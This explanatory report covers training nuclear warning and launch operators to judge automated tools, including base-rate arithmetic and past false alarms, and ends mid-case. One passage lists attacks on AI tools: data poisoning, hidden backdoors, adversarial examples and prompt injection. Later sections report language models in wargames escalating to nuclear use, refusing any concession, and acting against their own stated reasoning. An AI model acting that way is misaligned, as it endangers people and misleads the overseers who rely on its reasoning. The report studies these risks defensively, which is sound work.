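# Training nuclear operators to understand the limits of algorithms

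## Who are the operators, and where do algorithms enter nuclear decisions?

Training nuclear operators to understand the limits of algorithms means teaching the people who handle nuclear warnings and orders when to trust their automated tools and when not to. They work within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the system of people, sensors, computers and links that a nuclear-armed state uses to warn of attack, decide on nuclear use, and carry or withhold orders. Here, "operator" means anyone who uses, checks or passes on a tool's output in a nuclear decision, from the crew at a warning console to the staff who brief a leader.

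Most of what the public knows about NC3 concerns the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the American network comprises perhaps 250 separate ground, air and space systems, and sustaining and modernising it will cost an estimated $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Nobody designed the network as a whole. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces its growth, one programme at a time, from the Arctic radar line of the 1950s. The network must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order. According to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the nuclear forces, told Congress in 2019 that in 27 months he had never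 lost contact with those forces, but that he could not effectively explain why.

### From sensor to launch crew

Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System would be the first to detect an attack by intercontinental missiles, picking up the heat of the rocket engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would then track the missiles in mid-flight. Software processes the data before any person sees it. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), computers compare the signals with preset thresholds, for example for a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, and automatically generate an alert when the data exceed them.

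The alert goes to people who work in early warning, the detection and assessment of a possible missile attack. The software also computes each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, and checks the tracks against intelligence databases for signs of a false alarm. Staff in the command centres see the results on maps and dashboards and must verify them. Saltini and colleagues note that, because timelines are short, pre-configured software does much of the calculation and flags whatever is most urgent. The staff therefore check a nearly complete assessment, and presumably have no time to redo the calculations behind it.

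The next step is a formal judgement of whether North America, US forces or allies are under attack. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system gathers the sensor data for this judgement under a rule that the military calls dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service describes this as relying on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. Sunlight glinting off cloud may fool an infrared sensor, but it will not produce a ballistic track on a radar. Published accounts differ on how strict the rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. Hays (2026; not the same writer as Hayes) argues in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Both accounts may be true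 of different moments, since radars detect a missile later than satellites do and waiting for them uses up time.

If the warning holds up, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and the other command posts confer over secure links. Hays describes an escalating series of conferences. The first ones assess the warning data. As the evidence strengthens, a missile attack conference confirms the details of the launch and coordinates a response, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. The president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and STRATCOM take part, and each conference follows a structured script. In 1979 a training-tape error at NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, set off a false alarm that got as far as a threat assessment conference. In these conferences, the participants depend on how other people and their software have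 interpreted the sensor data. Programs at STRATCOM and NORAD also show the leadership response options and their consequences.

Only the president can order nuclear use. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase that holds war plans, authentication codes and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card. He chooses from options that STRATCOM's planners have prepared in advance or adapt during the crisis.

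Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. He does not divide this time among the steps, but detecting and assessing the attack and then sending and carrying out the order must take some of it, so the president has considerably less. The deadline is also partly a choice, since it matters most under launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is under way but before it lands. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would do that, wait for the first detonations, or ride out the attack and respond later. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that in other scenarios leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate.

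After the president gives an order, the command centre and STRATCOM turn it into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code that pre-programmed software helps to compose. They send the message by several radio and satellite routes at once. The crews of silo-based missiles, submarines and bombers receive and decode the message, confirm that it is authentic and, where the weapon has them, operate the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised arming. Two authorised people must confirm and act independently.

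A launch crew sees a coded message. Hayes obtained a 2020 STRATCOM instruction on testing that lists the crew's steps from transmission to weapon release, and in none of them does the crew reconsider whether the attack is real. STRATCOM measures crews by the probability that they will receive a valid message and do everything required within the time limit. Under the same instruction, 99% connectivity over a year is fully satisfactory for some of the radio links that serve the missile fields, and anything under 96% is unacceptable. The performance data themselves are secret. The difference between the two ends of the chain matters a good deal for training, because launch crews have to worry about software that could delay, corrupt or counterfeit an order, while the warning crew, the assessors and the conference staff have to worry about software that could give them wrong information about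 what is happening.

### Preset rules, learned patterns and language models

Computers have been part of NC3 from the start. In the 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air defence network, used some of the largest computers of the day to process radar data and guide interceptors. The first ballistic missile warning radars automatically filtered clutter from their returns, and by the 1970s warning satellites were distinguishing missile plumes from the background by their infrared signature.

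Much of this older automation is rule-based. Engineers write a condition, and the program checks whether the data meet it. For example, it might raise an alert if the heat exceeds a set level and the track follows a certain kind of curve. An operator can learn the condition and, in principle, work out why the program raised the alert.

In machine learning, developers give the program examples, such as tracks of missiles and tracks of other objects, instead of writing the condition themselves. The program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its answers fit the examples, then applies the fitted pattern to new tracks. The pattern may separate missiles from debris better than any rule an engineer could have written, but it can't be stated briefly for a crew to learn. A language model extends this approach to text. It produces text in answer to text, as chatbots do, and can summarise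 a stack of intelligence reports or draft a list of options in fluent prose.

Any of the three can be part of a decision-support system, software that assesses a situation or recommends an action and leaves a person free to accept or reject the result. Official statements tend to call all three "AI", so a reader often cannot tell whether an officer means a better filter for radar tracks or a chatbot for planners. The difference matters to operators because these tools fail in different ways.

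### What is public about AI in NC3

STRATCOM has been open about wanting AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that it was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". A month later he said that if a president told him what he wanted done, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also wanted help with intelligence products and with tracking the status of his own forces, and he denied that the command had, or ever would have, anything like the war-running computer in the film *WarGames*. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports both sets of remarks. In his written statement to Congress of March 2025, Cotton promised that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that a human would stay in the loop, meaning that a person must decide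 before a system's output takes effect. Admiral Richard Correll, who now leads STRATCOM, told its 2026 Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernised NC3, as Salem reported in *STRATCOM*. That statement leaves unclear how far the AI work extends to NC3.

The most concrete projects concern missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. To reduce false missile tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for a tool to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. The Missile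 Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that sort out missile trajectories in cluttered conditions. None of these accounts describes a learned model being used in the live warning system.

New satellites will change the warning crew's job with or without AI. Today's infrared satellites have passed certification, a formal process meant to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended, even under attack. The military is now adding larger numbers of smaller satellites in several orbits, and some may contribute data to NC3 without that certification. Hays asks how anyone should weigh this lower-quality data against certified data, and what happens to the assurance from certification when an AI tool combines the two, but he does not claim that anyone has the answers.

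Communications and maintenance are the other two areas where officers have said what they want from AI. At the 2025 panel that TWZ covered, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed that AI should pick the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces, because a human operator could not work it out with signals going in a hundred directions, some of them compromised. Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop, arguing that corrupted data would leave no way of knowing whether the AI's output was right. But if the operator cannot judge the routes without the tool, it is hard to see what he would check its output against. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force, on the same panel, suggested using AI to predict when NC3 systems will need maintenance. In August 2026, TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reported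 that the Air Force wants to use AI outside the decision chain, as a single interface to the missiles' maintenance data, which are scattered across some 60 disconnected systems.

Claims that go further than this rest on inference. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI into NC3 is already under way. They base this partly on STRATCOM's statements and partly on agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic have let the US nuclear weapons laboratories and their parent agency test language models. The agreements are weak evidence, since the laboratories do research and do not run the warning system or transmit orders. Saltini and colleagues also cite a naval data link that they expect to incorporate AI, though they acknowledge that its manufacturer does not mention AI. Shanahan, by contrast, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear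 state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems, which is hard to reconcile with the statement by Cotton that he himself quotes. In January 2026 Hays made a more useful distinction, writing that STRATCOM had begun exploring how AI can speed up human decisions, but that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

Secrecy limits how much more an outsider can learn. The directives governing the certification of NC3 systems are classified, as are NC3 test results. When STRATCOM released its testing instruction to Hayes's institute, it withheld even some unclassified passages, saying that together they would reveal classified relationships. A crew's instructors may well know the error rates of the tools on its consoles, but the public and most researchers who write about training such crews do not.

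### Other nuclear powers

Far less is public about the other nuclear-armed states, and most of it concerns who is in command. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast network from the Cold War under a single decision-maker. China's network is simpler and newer, and Saltini and colleagues argue that having no old hardware lets it adopt current technology faster. India and Pakistan both place control in collective bodies that their prime ministers chair, with command hubs close to the political centre. This information does not show what software these states' warning crews use. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not cover the tools that shape the information before that decision. The evidence about operators is therefore mostly American, and its lessons may not apply to a system with other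 sensors, shorter missile flight times or a different chain of command.

### The indirect route

AI can also influence a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, considers this all but certain. In a crisis, leaders look at intelligence assessments, imagery and reports of the conventional fighting, and AI already helps produce such material. Since 2017 the Pentagon's Project Maven has applied computer vision to surveillance data, and US agencies are trying out language models for office and analytical work. Agahi reports that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets during the 2026 war against Iran. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional missions, so a tool that the military buys for conventional operations may end up supplying information for a nuclear one.

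In a hypothetical case, an analyst at an intelligence agency asks a language model to summarise two days of reports on an adversary's mobile missile launchers. The summary changes "may have left their garrison" to "have left their garrison". The analyst's report goes up the chain with no note of how he wrote it, a second agency cites it, and a briefer tells the conference that two agencies agree. When an ambiguous satellite alert then arrives, everyone in the warning chain does their job correctly and their tools work, but the assessment team interprets the alert in the light of a dispersal that nobody has observed.

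Shanahan is particularly worried that decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events. He wants US security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Because AI can affect nuclear decisions indirectly through such assessments, some people who never use an NC3 console also need training to understand algorithms. Even a warning crew that knows its own software thoroughly may receive information containing errors from someone else's software.

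### Terms for trust and error

In the nuclear debate, the most common term from research on how people use automated tools is automation bias. Shanahan describes it as over-trust in machines and expects it to be worst under the time pressure, ambiguity and stress of a crisis. The opposite failure, in which a crew disregards a sound warning, gets less attention in that debate. The examples below are invented.

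| Term | Meaning | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The tendency to rely on an automated tool more than its accuracy warrants | A warning officer stops looking at the radar picture because the software that combines the sensors has been right all year. |
| Algorithm aversion | The tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is the better guide | After one false track, a crew ignores software that still tells missiles from debris better than the crew can. |
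| Error of commission | Acting on wrong advice from a tool | An assessment team reports an attack because the software has labelled a space launch as a missile. |
| Error of omission | Failing to act or notice because a tool gave no alert | A crew overlooks a real launch on its screen because no alarm has sounded. |
| Calibrated reliance | Trusting a tool as much as its accuracy in the present conditions warrants, and no more | A crew accepts the software's tracks on a routine day and insists on a second sensor once jamming begins. |

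Bias and aversion are tendencies that an experimenter can measure over many decisions, while errors of commission and omission are single events that can happen to an operator with neither tendency, through fatigue or bad luck. Training usually aims for calibrated reliance, which is more demanding than general suspicion. An officer who dismissed every alert as false would have been right about every warning of a nuclear attack on the United States to date, but would also dismiss a warning of a real attack.

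## What do operators need to know about how algorithms succeed and fail?

To rely on a tool to the right degree, operators need to know how accurate it is and what makes its accuracy rise or fall. They need to know which jobs it does well and under what conditions, but not how to build it. They also need to know what a failure looks like from the console, because machine-learning software usually produces the same kind of output when it has gone wrong as when it is working.

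### What the tools do well

Missile warning produces more data than people can comfortably examine. A team that won a Space Force innovation contest estimated that operators face more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That ratio implies only about five real events a month. A false alarm here is a track that is not a missile, rather than a mistaken warning of nuclear attack. The team proposed software based on operators' logs that would weigh dozens of features of each new track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and filter out most of the false ones. Northrop Grumman has developed track-sorting software for the same purpose. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reports that it removes four-fifths of the false tracks from the current infrared satellites, with operational use scheduled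 for 2025. At the team's ratio, that would leave about 240 false tracks for each real event.

This kind of sorting suits machine learning because there are many examples to learn from and people can usually find out afterwards whether a track was a missile. It works as long as new tracks resemble the logged ones. A crew needs to know what share of real launches the filter discards as well as what share of false tracks it removes, since a filter that discarded every track would remove 100% of the false ones. The filter is most likely to discard unusual launches, because the logs contain few examples of them, and the crew may then make an error of omission.

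Software can also merge data that used to appear on separate screens. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors and has let operators assess threats faster. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued for this kind of speed in a public debate covered by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. Each minute saved in working out what is happening leaves another minute for the decision. The benefit depends on whether the merged picture is accurate and shows where sensor data conflict. If operators have to reopen the separate feeds to check, they lose much of the time saved.

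Agahi adds two uses relevant to false alarms. Software can compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, which helps if its library contains that missile. It can also look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a malfunction. Technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. This second use works when a faulty sensor's data look abnormal, but the software may miss a slow drift or realistic false data. A real attack would also produce readings unlike anything in the record, so software that has learned to treat unusual readings as faults might mark a working sensor as broken just when the crew needs it.

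One advantage of a program is that it applies the same test at any hour and to every track, however many it has already processed. But it checks only for events its developers anticipated, and only while data are arriving. A quiet screen can mean that nothing is happening or that a data feed has failed, and a well-designed display makes the difference obvious.

### No nuclear war to learn from

Arguing against Mineiro in their debate, Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, asked what training data anyone has for nuclear war. There are none, but satellites have recorded many launches, so software can learn what a missile looks like. It can't learn from examples how a nuclear attack differs from a test, a space launch or a conventional strike, because no launch in the record was part of a nuclear attack. Agahi similarly writes that AI may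 be good at detecting launches, but whether a launch is a threat depends on political and military circumstances that the software may not take into account.

Developers fill gaps in real data with simulation. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, notes that extensive records exist for older ballistic missiles, but newer and less tested ones may require simulated data, as does anything to do with nuclear use. Software trained on simulated data absorbs the simulation's assumptions, such as how many missiles an adversary would fire first. Developers can also pass on their own biases unintentionally. Rautenbach gives the example of an Amazon program for sorting job applications, which learned to favour men because the company's past hires were mostly male. A warning tool could similarly learn to give too much weight to one country's routine activity.

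An operator cannot tell from the screen whether a track's label is based on thousands of real cases or on a contractor's guess, because the software displays both in the same format. To find out, crews have to consult the tool's documentation or an instructor who has read it.

### When conditions change

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the situation it now faces, is the most general way a good tool can fail. In training, a model that sorts tracks fits a boundary between the missiles and the other objects in its examples. In use, it places every new track on one side of that boundary, even tracks unlike any example, for which the boundary's position is more or less accidental. Rautenbach gives two laboratory cases, both from 2019 or earlier. Adding one or two random pixels to the screen ruined the play of a program that had consistently beaten Atari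 video games, and rotating the objects in a picture defeated some of the best image classifiers. Newer models may well be more robust, but they also work by fitting patterns to examples.

In missile warning, the shift could come from a new satellite, a new type of missile, jamming, or a regional war with many launches. Some of these changes are foreseeable. For example, the Space Force team expected more satellites and a changing geopolitical situation to increase the number of tracks, both real and false.

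Scharre worried most that a tool could be right every day in peacetime, earn people's trust, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its data. He also said that humans can adapt to novel conditions and AI can't, although human crews have no experience of nuclear war either. His claim about AI is too sweeping for the general-purpose models of 2026, but it is fair for the narrow tools that support NC3. According to Mishra and Reiner, these tools often need retraining when their environment changes.

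Sometimes an operator can see the shift because the number of alerts jumps or drops sharply, a track flickers between two labels, or the software's output doesn't match the raw sensor data. At other times the display looks normal, and the operator's only clue is knowing that something has changed, such as a software update the night before.

Distribution shift also affects preset rules. A heat threshold that suits one generation of rocket motors may miss motors that burn cooler. But a crew can read the threshold and work out what it will miss.

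### Hidden reasons and misleading scores

The crew can't do this with a deep-learning model. Mishra and Reiner write that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, and they associate these qualities with deterministic software, in which the same input always gives the same output. A deep-learning model can also be deterministic, but no one can read the reason for its answer, because the answer comes from calculations spread over hundreds or thousands of layers.

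The operator sees a label and perhaps a highlighted stretch of the track, but cannot tell whether the label is right for a bad reason. For example, if all the missiles in the training data came from a few launch sites, and the software has in effect learned to recognise those sites, it will label missiles correctly for years, until one comes from somewhere else.

Many tools show a confidence score next to the label. The Defense Innovation Unit wants such scores in its planned data-combining tool. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the tool as an attempt to reduce the confusion of missile defence. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the project, *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), results should appear within five seconds of new data arriving, and preferably within two. Nobody can check the underlying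 data at that speed, so crews will probably rely heavily on the score.

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. Of the tracks the software labels "missile" at 90%, nine in ten should be missiles. A learned model's raw scores are not automatically calibrated, because they mostly reflect how far an input lies from the boundary the model has fitted between categories. Developers can adjust the scores against known outcomes, but the adjustment is valid only for the conditions in which they collected those outcomes, and they have none for nuclear attack.

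A score can also be misleading when the mix of missiles and false tracks in service differs from the mix in training. In a hypothetical case, developers train a filter on equal numbers of each, and its scores are perfectly calibrated on that mix. In service, there are 1,200 false tracks for every missile. A track that scores 99% is then a missile only about 8% of the time, although the software works exactly as it did in the laboratory.

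### What an alarm means

The drop from 99% to 8% comes from the base rate, which is how common an event is before any new evidence arrives. The base rate of nuclear attack is very low, and an operator who ignores it will badly misread an alarm. A worked example with invented figures shows how large the error can be.

A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 ten-minute windows, or about once in two years. In calm times, the chance of an attack in any one window is 1 in 10 million. Over 10 million windows, or about 190 years, there would be one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms, so an alarm means about a 1% chance of attack.

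In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack in any one window might be 1 in 10,000. Ten million such windows would contain 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and raise the same 100 or so false alarms. An alarm would then mean about a 91% chance of attack, even though the sensor and the message on the screen are the same in both cases.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in the form of odds:

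odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)

Here the fraction in brackets is 0.99 ÷ 0.00001, or 99,000. An alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 99,000 whatever they were before, but in calm times that raises them only to about 1 in 100. Training should correct the mistake of reading "detects 99% of attacks" as "99% likely to be an attack". The absence of an alarm is also informative. In the crisis case, ten minutes without an alarm from a working sensor would cut the chance that an attack had begun in that window from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million.

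An alarm from a second sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds of an attack by another 99,000, provided the sensor is independent of the first. If the chance of an attack was 1% after the first alarm, the second raises it to about 99.9%. Independence means that when there is no attack, a false alarm from one sensor doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. If a shared fault caused the first alarm, the second sensor would have sounded whether or not there was an attack, so its alarm adds no information and the chance stays at 1%.

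The second sensor's alarm is much weaker evidence if the two sensors share even a few causes of false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of attack by only about 99, and the chance of attack is about 50%.

| Evidence (invented figures) | Chance of attack before | Chance of attack after |
|---|---|---|
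| One alarm in calm times | 1 in 10 million | about 1% |
| One alarm in a crisis | 1 in 10,000 | about 91% |
| One alarm in a crisis that makes false alarms ten times as frequent | 1 in 10,000 | about 50% |
| Two alarms from independent sensors | 1 in 10 million | about 99.9% |
| Two alarms, where 1 in 100 false alarms has a shared cause | 1 in 10 million | about 50% |
| Two alarms from the same fault | 1 in 10 million | about 1% |

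Dual phenomenology, the rule of seeking both infrared and radar evidence, is meant to give crews two independent sources, but shared software can make them dependent. If one program cleans both feeds, or merges them before the crew sees them, a bug in that program affects both. Similarly, two intelligence reports based on the same language model's summary count as a single source.

In practice, nobody knows the chance of attack before the alarm. Officers must judge it from the political situation, and two sensible officers could differ by a factor of a hundred. A crew can still use the arithmetic to work out how probable an attack must already have been for a single alarm to be convincing. A crisis may change the sensor's error rate as well as the chance of attack, because it brings more launches and more interference. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the 91% in the crisis case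 would fall to about 50%.

### Deliberate deception

All these calculations assume that errors happen by chance. An adversary can choose when an error happens and try to cause the same error in two sensors at once, which makes agreement between the sensors much weaker evidence that they are right.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists several ways to attack an AI tool. Attackers could poison the training data or tamper with the code, leaving a hidden weakness to exploit later. Once the tool is in service, they could feed it adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the tool mislabels them. Against a language model, they could use prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the model will process. The memo warns that such tampering can spread unnoticed because large models are opaque.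 It cites no such attack on a nuclear system.

A successful deception would probably look like a clean track or a tidy report with a high score. It could hide an attack as well as fake one. An adversary might also cause repeated, obvious errors so that the crew stops trusting a tool that still works. Operators can check for deception by consulting a source that would be hard to tamper with by the same method, such as the unprocessed radar return or a telephone call to the radar site. The memo recommends mock attacks that test the operators' behavior along with the software, which seems right because the operators are the real target of the deception.

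### Fluent text that is false

Operators will probably first encounter language models through reports that other people used them to write. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is giving AI for nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

A language model writes text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. A false statement can be as likely a continuation as a true one, and it is written in the same assured style. The Federation of American Scientists' memo calls this confabulation, though the more common word is hallucination. A person making something up often hesitates or becomes vague, and readers are used to noticing such cues, but generated text may not contain any.

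The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses factual questions on a broad range of topics to measure how often models guess when they lack the answer. Its "hallucination rate" counts only the questions that a model failed to get right, and is the percentage of them that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were false.

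The leading models' rates differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model.

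A model that answers more questions correctly does not necessarily guess less often when it can't answer. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than all but one other model, yet it guessed on most of the questions it could not answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, got about 5% wrong and declined the rest. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply that it got about 65% right and split the remainder evenly between wrong answers and refusals. Its users would get more correct answers than Carbon's, but about one in five of the answers they received would be false, compared with one in fourteen from Carbon. Some people would accept that for background reading. For a nuclear assessment, no answer is usually better than a plausible wrong one, because people are then more likely to look for the fact.

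The rates also change between versions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October the firm removed, added and corrected questions, so results from before and after are not strictly comparable (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the revised test, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor 59%. An operator's experience with one version is therefore a poor guide to the next, even when the name has barely changed.

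Analysts are more likely to ask the model to summarise a stack of reports than to answer quiz questions, and its error rate on summaries could be higher or lower. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends measuring confabulation on data like those the tool will handle, which for nuclear staff would mean highly sensitive material. Until someone does so, the practical defence is to trace each important statement back to a document and check that the summary keeps words such as "may" and "probably".

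### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models can also recommend actions, and two studies from 2026 examined what they choose in nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, stated its confidence in that forecast, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one and disclosed this only to the side whose action it had replaced.

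Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice turned GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

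Time limits affected the results most. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have called it cautious, even passive. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. The result still matters for nuclear staff, who would be working under a deadline throughout a missile attack.

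The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to their actions. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and in the same turn it threatened strategic nuclear strikes. In another, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real strike, but it forecast only a threat and lost to a nuclear attack that turn. Operators should not assume that a recommendation takes a risk into account just because the reasoning discusses that risk thoughtfully.

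Payne had models play national leaders and try to win, a role that no government has proposed to give them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to staff work by asking models to recommend a course of action. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied the wording and the country the model was advising. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

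Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two planners who ask the same model the same question could therefore get opposite advice, each with a persuasive rationale. Some of the variation may come from the set-up, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and left the models' usual randomness on. Turning the randomness down would make the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily better. Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, was also the most likely to choose nuclear use, though it did so in just 1.9% of its answers.

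When Jensen and colleagues added sentences stating that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models. The country being advised had a larger effect than this wording. Averaged over the models, the share was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias, since some states threaten early use.

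Every model chose actual nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, which seems inconsistent with Payne's games, and GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. The figures measure different things, because a player in a game has many turns in which to cross a threshold. Payne's players also had an opponent to beat. Together, the studies suggest that a model has no fixed inclination towards nuclear use that staff could look up in advance. Its answer depends on the role, the deadline and the question. Neither study compared the models with people who faced the same choices, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Jensen and colleagues add that any system in service, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently and needs separate testing.

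### Questions to answer before relying on a tool

Rautenbach suggests that simply understanding these limits could lead to more training and a healthy scepticism among operators, although people can know a tool's limits and still over-trust it. An operator should be able to answer the questions below about any tool, if possible from its test results. It is acceptable for an answer to be unknown, as long as the crew learns this before an alarm.

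- Does the tool apply a preset rule, a pattern learned from examples or a language model, and what exactly does its output claim?
- Which of its outputs rest on real events, and which only on simulations?
- How often does it miss a real event, how often does it report a false one, and under what conditions did anyone measure this?
- What has changed since then in the sensors, the software version, the adversary's missiles or the amount of interference?
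- When the tool shows 90% confidence, how often is it right?
- How likely was an attack before this alarm, and how far should the alarm raise that estimate?
- Which other sources agree, and do they share a sensor, a program, a database or an earlier report with this one?
- Could an adversary have produced this input on purpose?
- What does the screen show when the tool has failed or stopped receiving data, and how does that differ from a quiet day?
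- If the output is text, which document supports each important statement, and does the advice stay the same when someone asks again in other words?
- What can the crew still check without the tool in the time that remains?

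## What did operators' knowledge contribute in past false alarms?

Past false alarms show which of these questions operators could answer when an alarm sounded. An operator who doubts an alarm can draw on knowledge of how the machine fails, an idea of what a real attack would look like, or reports from other sensors. The best-documented cases are two at NORAD, in November 1979 and June 1980, and one in the Soviet Union in September 1983. Declassified memos and a Senate inquiry cover the American cases, while most of what is known about the Soviet case comes from what the officer in charge said years later.

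### November 1979: a test scenario on the live display

On 9 November 1979, screens in NORAD's command post at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. It also appeared on screens at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The warning came from a test scenario in NORAD's own computers. Crews had seen false warnings before, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that this one had the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. Whoever wrote the scenario presumably intended that, so knowing what an attack should look like did not help crews recognise the false alarm.

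In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that Secretary of Defense Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute, because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none.

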